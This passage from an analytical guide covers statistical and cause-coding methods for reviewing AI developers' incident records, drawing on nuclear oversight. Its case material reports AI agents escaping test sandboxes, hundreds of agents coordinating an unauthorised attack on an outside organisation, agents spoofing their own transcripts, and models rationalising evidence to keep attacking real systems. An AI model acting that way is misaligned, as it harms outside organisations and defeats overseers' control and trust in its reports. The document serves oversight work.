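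Adding together several gaps between incidents makes the chart much better at detecting moderate change. Suppose the reviewer will accept one false alarm for every 80 incidents. If the incident rate doubles, a chart of single gaps needs about 40 incidents on average to signal, while a chart that adds four gaps together needs about 14. If the doubled rate is one incident every 100 days, 14 incidents take almost four years. A tenfold increase from the original rate would be much easier to detect, because four gaps would total about 80 days and the chart would almost certainly signal at the first opportunity. When failures are rare and serious, a reviewer can therefore expect statistics to reveal a collapse in safety but not a gradual decline.

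Hospitals often use a related chart, the g chart, which counts the cases between events. *How to Display Results for Rare Events* (Walberg and Brustad, 2019) uses it to plot the number of operations between serious infections at a Norwegian hospital trust. According to *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, the g chart may show a change sooner than monthly percentages do because it doesn't restart each month.

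A reviewer can do the same with AI incidents by counting agent runs between them instead of days. If a developer doubles its runs and its incident rate per run stays the same, the gap in days halves but the gap in runs does not change. *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* describes a more flexible method for pipeline accidents, which recalculates the control limits at each failure. This would suit a developer whose expected rate changes for known reasons. Unusually long gaps can also suggest improvement, though a quiet period needs a separate test.

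### One incident or hundreds

Every method so far depends on counting independent events. The Hugging Face breach shows how difficult this can be. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives several numbers a reviewer might use.

| What the reviewer counts | Number | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that OpenAI launched in the tests | Tens of thousands | A measure of exposure |
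| Agents that used the shared message board | About 1,200 | How far unauthorised communication spread |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | The size of the incident |
| Attacks on Hugging Face | 1 | Whether such attacks are becoming more frequent |

Counting 700 incidents would be a mistake in a test for a trend. The Poisson model assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely, but here it plainly did, because the agents shared information and gave one another tasks. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received assignments, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack.

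For judging whether OpenAI's practice is getting worse, it is better to record one attack involving about 700 agents than 700 separate incidents. The agents' decisions all came from the same test programme, with the same shared infrastructure and safeguards. A single entry allows a fair comparison with months in which no such attack happened, and recording the number of agents shows that this attack was unusually large. There is still a reasonable argument for the larger number, because each agent could have refused, and METR found that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Someone studying how a model behaves under pressure from other agents would want to know that about 700 of 1,200 took part.

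Deciding when the incident began is harder. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI has said the behaviour behind the breach emerged more than two months beforehand, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A reviewer could count all of this as one long incident or as several.

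A practical rule is to count later events as a new incident if the developer had a realistic opportunity to notice and stop the previous one. Under this rule, 700 agents acting together over two days would be one incident, while an escape from a test environment in May and an attack in July would be two. The rule has the advantage of counting a developer's failure to respond. However, the same weakness could have led to both the May and July incidents, so a reviewer should not treat them as independent evidence that the rate has risen.

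Nobody has settled these questions for AI incidents in general. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list as open problems how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. They also ask how to count harm from one model when that harm is spread across many people or separate deployments.

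The same difficulty arises in ordinary record-keeping. A misconfigured test might produce one entry from the security team, another from the engineers who ran the test, and a third from the customer whose system it reached. Even modest duplication can change a result. If every event in the example with 4 incidents and then 14 had produced two log entries, the true counts would be 2 and 7, and the p-value would rise from 0.015 to 0.09. A developer can prevent this by giving each entry an episode number, so that a reviewer can count either entries or episodes. Grouping different episodes by their underlying cause is a separate task.

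### When counts scatter too widely

Counts often vary more than the Poisson model predicts, even after a reviewer removes duplicates. Statisticians call this overdispersion. It happens when incidents trigger one another, or when the true rate goes up and down, for example because a developer runs dangerous tests only in some months.

The choice of what to count can create overdispersion by itself. When Abraham and colleagues counted driverless-car incidents by the date of the incident, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean. Elsewhere in the same paper they give a ratio of 12 to 14, which appears to come from counting press reports.

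The standard remedy is the negative binomial distribution. It has a second number, the dispersion α, which allows the variance to exceed the mean:

variance = mean + α × mean²

If the mean is 2 and α is 0.5, the variance is 4, compared with 2 under the Poisson model. Six or more incidents then occur by chance in about 6 per cent of months, or once in 16 months instead of once in 60. A reviewer who used the Poisson limit would get nearly four times as many false alarms as planned. Raising the limit to 8 lowers the monthly chance to 2 per cent, but increases the average wait to detect a doubled rate to about seven months.

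The negative binomial model needs a good estimate of α, and a year of monthly counts gives a poor one. Abraham and colleagues fitted the model to more than ten years of driverless-car incidents and found that it fitted scarcely better than the Poisson. For a new developer, a reviewer may have to try several values of α and check whether the signal remains. The model also does not fix the problem of counting 700 agents as 700 incidents, because one such month would overwhelm any sensible estimate of the variance.

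It is best for the reviewer to choose the model, like the measure of exposure, before seeing the result. Using a negative binomial model, Abraham and colleagues found a significant rise in driverless-car incidents, of about 44 per cent every 37 months (p = 0.007). When they instead fitted a straight line to the monthly counts, they found almost no trend (p = 0.775). They caution that the two analyses are not directly comparable, and attribute the rise in the first to wider use and better reporting.

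### New models and old baselines

The Poisson model assumes a constant incident rate, but a new AI model can change that rate suddenly. It may attempt longer tasks, use more tools, or misbehave in ways the old one did not. A baseline from the old model then describes a system the developer no longer runs, which is a good reason to start a new baseline.

AI developers release models too often for a new baseline to become reliable. A model that averages 2 incidents a month will produce about 6 in three months of service, and from that count the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.9 a month. A control limit high enough to allow for this would miss most doublings of the incident rate, and the developer would have replaced the model by the time the reviewer had a better estimate.

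Resetting the baseline can also hide a steady rise in incidents. Suppose a developer releases one model each quarter for a year, and the quarters have equal exposure and 6, 9, 12 and 18 incidents.

| Comparison | Incidents | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Second model with first | 9 and 6 | 0.30 |
| Third model with second | 12 and 9 | 0.33 |
| Fourth model with third | 18 and 12 | 0.18 |
| Fourth model with first | 18 and 6 | 0.011 |

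None of the models is significantly worse than the one before it, yet the number of incidents has tripled. A reviewer who resets the baseline at every release would never detect the increase. Walberg and Brustad's infection charts partly solve this with a delayed moving baseline, an average of past events that leaves out the most recent ones. The delay keeps a sudden rise in infections from immediately raising the baseline the hospital compares it with. But if results worsen slowly, a moving baseline will eventually worsen with them.

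A reviewer of an AI developer therefore needs two baselines. A new baseline for each model shows whether that model has become less safe since its release. A fixed baseline, from a period the reviewer chose in advance, shows whether the developer is releasing less safe models than it used to. The fixed baseline matters more for judging the developer's practice, which includes deciding whether a model is ready for release. A developer may fairly object that newer models do harder and riskier work, but the reviewer can account for much of that difference by comparing rates for the same kind of task.

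The rule for resetting the baseline should also be written down before the release. Otherwise a developer could declare a new baseline after every bad month and usually find some technical change to justify it.

### Acting before the numbers are significant

Significance tests are a poor guide to the most serious incidents. If a developer has had one such incident every 200 days on average, the probability of at least one in any 60 days is 26 per cent, so a single incident in that period cannot be statistically significant. Two incidents would be, with a p-value of about 0.04. A reviewer who relied on significance would therefore have to wait for a second serious incident, however much damage the first had done.

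OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face breach shows why it would be unwise to wait for evidence of a trend before acting. The company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An escape from a closed test should be examined immediately because the next one could do serious harm, so OpenAI would have had good reason to act even if escapes had been becoming less frequent.

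Weighting incidents by severity still requires judgement. Abraham and colleagues gave driverless-car incidents 1, 3, 10 or 50 points according to their severity. The weighted total seemed to rise over time, but the p-value was 0.078 and only 3 of the 75 incidents scored 10. None scored 50, although the record included two well-known fatal crashes. The ratings came from a scale for national-security impact, not physical harm. With so few serious incidents, the choice of scale can affect the result more than the incidents themselves.

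A better approach is to list in advance the kinds of incident that the reviewer will examine even if they happen only once. The list might include physical injury, an agent's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, and deliberate deception of the people overseeing a model. It should also include near misses where only luck prevented serious harm. For everything else, the reviewer can use the statistical rules and accept that some rises will take longer to detect.

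Incidents that prompt a review should not also be used to show a trend. Suppose a reviewer examines a developer's record because it had 7 incidents in June, then compares June with the average of earlier months. The comparison will almost certainly show a rise, because the reviewer would not have made it after an ordinary month. To test whether the rate has increased, the reviewer should exclude June and count incidents from July onward.

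## Failures that share a cause, such as poor communication

A developer's incident count can stay level for years while its staff repeat the same mistake. Control charts cannot detect the repetition, because they count incidents without recording their causes. To find a repeated mistake, a reviewer has to sort the incidents by cause.

The aim is to find a common cause, an underlying weakness that contributed to several incidents. Poor communication is a good example because its effects can look very different. If a company's teams do not tell each other what they have changed, an agent might run with the wrong permissions one month, and a customer might never hear about a data leak the next.

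### Resemblance and timing

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Willison (2026) wrote on his technology blog that this was "turning into something of a pattern", with the Hugging Face breach in mind, which OpenAI had disclosed the week before.

In both events, a model taking a test of hacking skill reached the internet and broke into an outside organisation. But Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown security flaw to leave a closed test environment, while its own had used a connection that was already open. OpenAI therefore needed a stronger barrier, and Anthropic needed someone to check that a barrier existed. The 19 actions that the UK's AI Security Institute documented look similar too, but according to ComplexDiscovery, the institute had turned on internet access deliberately.

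Failures close together in time can also have separate causes. Claude's answers were intermittently worse between August and early September 2025, and Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three infrastructure bugs. Someone who saw only the complaints might have looked for a single cause. Anthropic denied one such explanation, that it had lowered quality to cope with demand. Conversely, Anthropic's four hacking-test incidents were months apart, but all began with an open connection that should have been closed.

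A reviewer can test whether a weakness is a common cause by asking whether each incident would still have been likely without it. Anthropic, for example, believes that none of its own four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### The NRC's cause codes

A cause code is a label from a fixed list that identifies the type of cause behind an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI industry has no standard system for classifying incidents. American nuclear inspectors have used one for years.

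Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attach a code called a cross-cutting aspect to their findings at nuclear plants. The aspects are called cross-cutting because the same weakness can affect any part of a plant's safety work. NRC's *Aspects Within the Cross-Cutting Areas* (2019) defines a cross-cutting aspect as the characteristic of performance that is the primary cause of the deficiency or the most significant contributing cause. In routine work, inspectors choose from 23 aspects, of which 14 concern human performance, 6 concern how the plant finds and fixes problems, and 3 concern whether staff can raise safety concerns freely. The NRC still listed the 2019 edition as current in September 2026.

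Four aspects deal directly with communication. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents.

| Aspect | NRC wording | Possible failure at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork (H.4) | Individuals and work groups "communicate and coordinate their activities within and across organizational boundaries" to maintain nuclear safety | A developer and its testing contractor each assume that the other has closed the internet connection |
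| Bases for Decisions (H.10) | Leaders explain promptly the "bases for operational and organizational decisions" | Managers relax a monitoring rule without telling the test team why |
| Free Flow of Information (S.3) | Individuals "communicate openly and candidly, both up, down ...", and with auditors and regulators | An engineer notices a strange log entry but is afraid to mention it |
| Work Process Communications (X.9) | Individuals "incorporate safety communications in work activities" | One shift hands a long test to the next without a note on its status |

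Work Process Communications is one of 12 supplemental aspects, which inspectors use only when they assess safety culture during extra inspections. An analyst who searched routine findings for a code with "communication" in its title would therefore find nothing, even at a plant with poor communication, and so has to read the codes' definitions.

The NRC treats a pattern of repeated codes as a possible sign of a weakening safety culture, but it draws conclusions about culture only from assessments by qualified staff.

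A new list of codes disrupts comparisons over time, just as new counting rules do. When the NRC revised its aspects in 2013, it split one old code, H.3(b), into Teamwork and Work Management. The NRC published a conversion table, but someone would still have to reread a plant's old H.3(b) findings to learn how many would now count as failures of teamwork. Sidhu and colleagues list the same difficulty among the open problems for AI, where categories go out of date quickly. A developer that keeps a full account of each incident, and not only its code, can recode the whole series when the list changes.

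### Reconstructing each event

Before assigning any code, the reviewer needs a timeline of each event that shows who decided what, who told whom, and what each person knew at the time. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for such a timeline in August, after one of the company's models broke into an outside system during a test. The office wanted time-stamped entries from the model's first unauthorised or anomalous action to the final repair, and an explanation of the "misconfiguration" that Meta had blamed. It also asked what standards Meta had for isolating such tests and whether staff had followed them. The reviewer needs those answers to choose a code, because staff ignoring a rule is a different cause from the company never having written one.

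For the agent's part in an event, a reviewer can use the framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It divides causes into three kinds:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions.
- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task or access to more tools than the task requires.
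- Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive errors that come just before the harm. Ezell and colleagues also list what an investigator needs to test each explanation: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

The framework explains an agent's conduct better than its developer's. For example, it would classify an open internet connection as excessive access to tools, which does not show who was supposed to close the connection. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, that covers more of the organisation. Its four levels are organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions for unsafe acts, and the acts themselves. A trend reviewer also needs the upper levels,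 which require different records. Sidhu and colleagues mention documented safeguards, oversight structures and the routes by which staff approve or escalate decisions.

An agent's log can be unreliable evidence. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, agents had spoofed 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined. A reviewer should check an agent's log against records the agent could not alter, such as network logs on a separate system.

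### Two coders and a measure of agreement

Two people should then read the same timelines and assign codes without seeing each other's choices or knowing which pattern the reviewer suspects. A coder who has heard that the company has a communication problem will tend to find one.

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because its designers assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One of these schemes marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". A developer's record could usefully do the same, because people classifying incidents often have to guess at a cause before the investigation is complete.

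The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 60 incidents involved a communication failure.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 8 | 4 |
| **First coder: no** | 4 | 44 |

The two coders agreed on 52 of the 60 incidents, or 87 per cent. Each found a communication failure in 12 incidents, or 20 per cent. If they had picked those incidents at random, they would have agreed about 68 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is therefore (0.867 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values above 0.6 as substantial agreement, though the cut-off is only a convention. At least one coder found a communication failure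 in 16 incidents, but both coders found one in only eight of these.

The coders can discuss their disagreements once somebody has calculated kappa, and should keep both the original and the agreed codes. If most disputes concern the same two codes, their definitions probably overlap and need rewriting.

### From a code to a specific hand-off

Grouping incidents by code only identifies possible shared causes. A late warning to a customer and a vague instruction to a contractor might both carry the communication code, but no single change would have prevented both. The reviewer has to go back to the timelines in each group and look for a specific decision or failed hand-off that recurs. A failed hand-off recurs when the same parties fail to pass on the same kind of information at the same stage of the work.

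Knowing which areas the incidents occurred in also helps identify a shared cause. The NRC treats procedure failures in one area as a possible sign of a local weakness, and failures in several areas as a possible sign of a broader one. Different areas usually have different people, supervisors and procedures, so a single careless supervisor cannot easily explain the same failure in emergency planning, radiation protection and security. The cause is more likely to be something those areas share, such as training, staffing or senior management.

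The NRC uses the distinction to decide where its inspectors should look next, not as proof of a weakness. At an AI developer, the equivalent areas could be model testing, cybersecurity, data handling and customer products. If the failures were all in testing, a reviewer would interview the testing team, but failures in all four areas would lead them to ask how the company trains its staff and plans its work. A reviewer should first check that the areas are separate, because one overworked infrastructure team may serve all four.

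### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 12 incidents in a year and the coders assign the communication code to five of them. In earlier years, 15 per cent of its incidents carried this code, so about two would be expected. If that rate hasn't changed, the chance of five or more is about 2.4 per cent.

This figure is correct only if the reviewer decided before seeing the results to examine communication. If the reviewer instead searched ten independent codes, each with the same usual share, the chance that at least one would appear five or more times is about 22 per cent.

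| Incidents with the code, out of 12 | Chance for one code chosen in advance | Chance for at least one of ten codes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 26% | 95% |
| 4 or more | 9% | 62% |
| 5 or more | 2.4% | 22% |
| 6 or more | 0.5% | 5% |

The table also shows why agreement between coders matters. If they agree on the communication code in only four incidents, the chance for a single code rises from 2.4 to 9 per cent, so one disputed label can determine whether the result counts as a signal.

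The usual share is uncertain too. If the 15 per cent came from 6 of 40 earlier incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, five or more of the 12 incidents would have the code by chance more than a quarter of the time. The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent, so five reports from one badly prepared test would have to be counted as one incident.

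The reviewer then reads the five timelines. One concerns a customer who learned of a fault too late. In the other four, the testing team never told the infrastructure team that a test required a closed network. The reviewer can now make a much more specific claim, naming a hand-off that somebody can check and repair. The four incidents would deserve attention even if the percentages in the table had been unremarkable.

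### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's four incidents all took place in hacking exercises built by Irregular, a company with roughly 45 employees that tests models for the largest developers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access, which Anthropic attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

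These conditions were the same in every exercise, but the exercises also had other problems, and the models behaved differently. The table draws on Anthropic's two accounts and a report by SC Media.

| Model | Further problem with the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The target stopped working | Tried eight times to end the task, then attacked an outside machine |
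| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Mixed signs of whether the setting was real | Explained away the evidence that it was |
| Internal research model | The target shut down after a day | Decided the internet was a replica, but stopped when it realised its mistake |

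In September, Anthropic named two alignment failures in this behaviour: "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and "recklessness", which means pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. The clearest example of biased reasoning comes from Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident, the model classified 1 per cent of the responses it received as signs of a real system. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same responses without the earlier context classified 79 per cent of them as real.

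The open connection gave the models an opportunity to do harm, and their alignment affected what they did with it. A reviewer should record both causes because they need different remedies. Anthropic could have prevented all four incidents by closing the connection, but Mythos 5 would have remained just as reckless. If it had improved only the models, they might have stopped sooner, but the next test would still have run on the open internet. The Next Web called the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. That fairly describes how the models got access but omits the role of their alignment.

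The alignment failures do not have a clear common cause. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it identified one decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. The company had prepared exercises that taught models to accept failure when a task was impossible, but left them out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Staff also found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the median score was 4 for the released model and 2 for an experimental version trained with more such exercises. The decision helps explain why the Mythos 5 incident was the most worrying of the four, but it cannot explain the other three, which involved other models.

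### What the misunderstanding was

Describing the incidents as a communication failure depends heavily on Anthropic's word "misunderstanding". Anthropic also calls the problem a "misconfiguration" and says that neither company knew about it, so it is not obvious what they misunderstood. Perhaps each believed the other had closed the internet connection, which would be a failure of communication. Or an Irregular engineer may have chosen the wrong setting after everybody had agreed on the right one, which would be a technical error. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", which fits either explanation.

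Other causes are better documented. Anthropic says both companies could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs as the tests ran, and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Two coders using the NRC's list might reasonably disagree over the primary cause. One might choose Teamwork, because the failure crossed an organisational boundary, while the other might choose Field Presence (H.2), which covers poor oversight of contractors. Field Presence is the safer choice on the public evidence, because it requires only that Anthropic failed to verify a contractor's work, which Anthropic has in effect admitted.

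Early news reports can lead a reviewer to record the wrong cause. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding and that the models did not "escape". A reviewer who classified the incident from the original story would have recorded the cause as a failed barrier rather than a misunderstanding.

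Another possible common cause is that Anthropic and its partners had no reliable way to stop a run when its practice system broke. In three of the four exercise incidents, the model had trouble reaching its target or the target had failed. Anthropic's visa applications, which came from an ordinary form-filling task, began similarly when a practice copy of the form did not load. This explanation is only a hypothesis, since many exercises may break without any harm, but a reviewer with the full record could test it in a few days.

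### The same partner at four developers

Other Irregular clients besides Anthropic were affected. Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta model exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. OpenAI blamed a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular for an incident separate from the Hugging Face breach, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* adds that OpenAI's model attacked a website with the same name as its fictional target, which is very similar to what happened with Opus 4.7.

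Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular described the breaches at all four developers as one issue and said it had told the companies in late July. The companies then disclosed their incidents separately over seven weeks, ending with Google's, so a reader who followed the announcements would have seen four separate stories.

The four developers' disclosures together make the common cause clearer than any one company's record could. Before the other three disclosures, an outsider could have suspected that Anthropic was unusually bad at communicating with contractors. Four developers, each with its own staff and contract, are much less likely to have separately had the same misunderstanding with Irregular, and one fault in Irregular's environment is a simpler explanation. Each developer also had a weakness of its own, because it didn't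 catch the fault before its models attacked somebody.

Everyone who has described the cause has a stake in how it is described. The developers look better if the error was Irregular's, and Irregular benefits if the incidents sound like one minor fault. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes the company as insisting that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, has also said that the models made the error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of wording its account so that several compromises sounded like a single incident.

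Irregular has not published the total number of cases. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that a spokesperson called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients were affected. Google's case emerged the following month. One fault can cause several incidents, so a record should have a separate entry for each incident and a field that links them to the shared fault. Public databases do not yet do this consistently. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combines the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in one incident, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) lists the Meta case again separately.

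Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors who review a possible supplier deficiency are expected to give a specialist branch the supplier's name and a description of the problem, so that reports from different plants can be connected. The NRC also lets inspectors read the central records of companies that own several plants, which once helped reveal a problem with biodiesel fuel at more than one site. California's SB 53 has no equivalent. Even if the law had required all four developers to report, their reports would not have had to name Irregular.

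### What METR has examined

METR has investigated the Hugging Face breach and agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, but it has so far reported little about organisational causes. At OpenAI, it concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored their test worked. That finding concerns the agents' motives, and by agreement METR did not assess the company's safeguards.

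METR's general proposal for such investigations has a similar emphasis. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish the scope of the misbehaviour and the motives behind it, then trace those motives to the conditions of training and deployment. An investigator could follow this plan and learn a lot about Mythos 5 without asking who was supposed to close the connection.

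The agreement with Anthropic gives METR a better opportunity to examine communication between the companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an initial eight-week investigation with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Employees could explain what Anthropic told Irregular and how Irregular replied. METR is not known to have published its findings, and the agreement does not appear to cover Irregular's staff, who would know Irregular's side of the communication.

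### Objections to the method

Communication can easily become a catch-all code, because in almost any organisational failure somebody did not tell somebody else something. A reviewer who applies the code every time this happens will find a communication problem at every company. Coders should therefore have to name the sender, the recipient, the information, and the time by which the recipient needed it. If they cannot, they should choose another code or mark this one as "potential". By this standard, communication is only a potential cause of Anthropic's four incidents, because the parties and the information are known, but not which company was supposed to tell the other about the connection, or when.

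Hindsight can also bias the coders who classify incidents by cause. An unanswered email looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows that a breach followed, but staff may have received hundreds of similar emails that led to nothing. Coders can reduce this bias by reading the messages in order, without knowing the outcome, and marking the ones they would have acted on.

Comparing the incidents with uneventful tests also helps. In all four incidents in the invented example, nobody had told the infrastructure team that the test needed a closed network. If that message was missing from only 10 per cent of tests that went well, its absence from all four incidents is very hard to explain by chance. If it was missing from 80 per cent of them, all four incidents would lack it by chance about 41 per cent of the time. In that case, the missing message might still have contributed to the harm,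 but it would not explain why these tests went wrong when most others did not.

The main practical difficulty is that an incident usually has several causes. Anthropic's incidents involved an open connection, incomplete instructions, poor monitoring and biased reasoning, and a system that allows one code per incident would leave out most of these. The NRC records a single primary or most significant cause, which makes counting simple, but two inspectors may rank the same causes differently. A better record would mark one cause as primary and list the rest as contributing. The usual share of each code must then be calculated from incidents coded in the same way. In the example with ten codes at 15 per cent each, the average incident has 1.5 codes. If a company had previously allowed only one code per incident, most codes would appear in a larger share of incidents as soon as it changed the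 rule.

### Evidence that would refute a common cause

A claim of common cause should be specific enough for evidence to disprove it. In the invented example, the timelines might show that the infrastructure team received the messages and left the network open anyway. The claim that communication failed would then be wrong, and the reviewer would have to ask why the team did not act. The claim would also be weaker if similar incidents were just as frequent in tests where the hand-off had worked.

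The configuration history of each test would be the most useful evidence in the Irregular cases. If one connection was open because a developer had asked for it and another because an engineer had chosen the wrong setting, Irregular would be wrong to describe the cases as a single issue, though the developers might still share the weakness of not checking. If the same faulty template appeared in every test, the common cause would be very well established, and most remaining questions would be about why nobody had noticed it.

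It would also help to know what share of Anthropic's hacking tests Irregular built. If it built 90 per cent, there would be about a 66 per cent chance of all four incidents occurring in its tests, even if they were no riskier than anyone else's. If it built 20 per cent, the chance would be less than 1 in 600. Anthropic uses several outside partners for these tests but has not published the proportions.

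## When a pattern should bring stronger oversight

An escalation threshold is a condition, set in advance, at which a pattern in a developer's record brings stronger oversight, such as an extra inspection. Suppose a reviewer finds that a developer's testing team keeps failing to tell its infrastructure team when a test needs a closed network. The threshold determines whether the developer can fix the problem alone or needs closer supervision.

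A reporting threshold only determines which events a developer must disclose. California's SB 53 does not specify what the state should do differently after a third report from the same company. Article 88 of the EU's medical-device law covers patterns, but it too requires only a report. A regulator also needs a threshold for stronger oversight, because a dozen near misses with the same cause could justify an audit even if the developer did not have to report any of them.

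### Severity, accumulation and persistence

A severity rule increases oversight after a single sufficiently serious event. GovAI's proposal to require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses is an example. An accumulation rule increases oversight when the number of events in a period reaches a limit. A persistence rule increases oversight when a problem lasts for several successive periods.

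A severity rule misses small failures, however many there are. An accumulation rule takes effect only after enough incidents have built up, and a growing company reaches the limit sooner even if its incident rate has not changed. A persistence rule misses a very bad quarter if the next one is quiet. The NRC uses all three together.

### The NRC's Action Matrix

Since 2000 the NRC has used a published table, the Action Matrix, to decide how closely to supervise each nuclear plant. The current version is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, issued on 14 May 2026. The matrix combines inspection findings with performance indicators, statistics that plant operators submit every quarter on matters such as radiation protection. Each finding or indicator has one of four colours, from green (very low safety significance) to red (high), and these colours determine the plant's column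 in the matrix.

| Column | Condition | Inspection | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Every input is green, or is a white finding that the operator identified itself | Routine | The operator corrects its own problems |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any other white input | Routine, plus a review of the operator's analysis of causes | A meeting with an NRC branch chief or division director |
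| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow input | A larger review, with an independent check of how far the problem extends | A meeting with the head of the NRC's regional office |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degradation | Two or more yellow inputs, or one red | The broadest review, including the plant's safety culture | An improvement plan, and normally a meeting with the NRC's commissioners within six months |
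| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | A separate process for plants that are shut down | An order to shut down |

A single red finding moves a plant straight from column 1 to column 4 because of its severity, and two yellow inputs do the same by accumulation. Persistence matters less, but the commissioners may summon an operator that has been in column 3 for three years. According to one passage of the May edition, a plant also moves to column 4 if it has had a yellow input in the same area of safety for more than five consecutive quarters. The list of conditions for column 4 omits this rule, so its status is unclear.

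Even this table leaves the most serious decisions to judgement. In column 4, the NRC must issue a letter recording what the operator has agreed to do. It must also consider stronger measures, such as a demand for information or an order to shut down, but it does not have to use them. One of its examples of unacceptable performance is a pattern of management failing to stop significant problems from recurring, but it gives no numerical threshold for such a pattern.

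The NRC's timing rules can determine which column a plant is in, and they remove much of the benefit of delay. A serious finding counts from the start of the quarter in which inspectors first told the operator about it, even if the NRC takes months to settle the colour. Suppose a plant resolves one yellow finding in February, and in March inspectors report another problem, which the NRC rates yellow in June. The second finding counts from 1 January, so it overlaps with the first and the plant goes into column 4. An operator can appeal against a rating, but the rating stands until the NRC changes it in writing.

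The NRC also avoids counting one failure twice. If a serious finding and a poor indicator have the same underlying cause, staff count only one of them, choosing whichever puts the plant in the higher column. A regulator of AI developers could use this rule for duplicate entries about one event, but it should not apply it to separate incidents with a common cause, because that would hide the repetition it is looking for.

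### Fewer ways to accumulate

Until the 2026 revision, three white inputs in one area of safety also moved a plant to column 3. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) proposed ending this rule. The staff argued that white findings have limited significance however many there are, and that no plant had reached column 3 through accumulated white inputs since 2015. They conceded that without the rule, a plant with persistent problems might stay in column 2 too long.

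The old rule may have been useful even though ten years passed without a case. Operators may have worked harder to avoid a third white finding because they knew what would follow. Several white inputs in one area still have some effect, since the NRC expects the operator to analyse their causes together. But the old rule is the better model for an AI developer, whose repeated moderate failures may be the best warning available.

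The NRC also stopped counting white findings that the operator identified itself, though inspectors still check the repair. The staff wanted to reward operators for looking for problems, and estimated that operators had identified about 20 per cent of white findings between 2015 and 2024. They warned that the change could mask declining performance and lead to arguments about who deserved credit for a finding. An AI regulator could reduce the risk of masking a decline by leaving self-identified incidents out of the escalation count but keeping them in the trend analysis.

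### How the NRC approves exceptions

The response in the Action Matrix occasionally does not suit the case, for example because inspectors have found a type of problem that the NRC's rating method did not anticipate. The NRC can then deviate from the matrix, either to do more or to do less:

1. The regional office writes a memorandum that describes the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the alternative it proposes and its reasons.
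2. The director of the NRC's reactor office agrees to the request.
3. The Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official, approves it and informs the commissioners.
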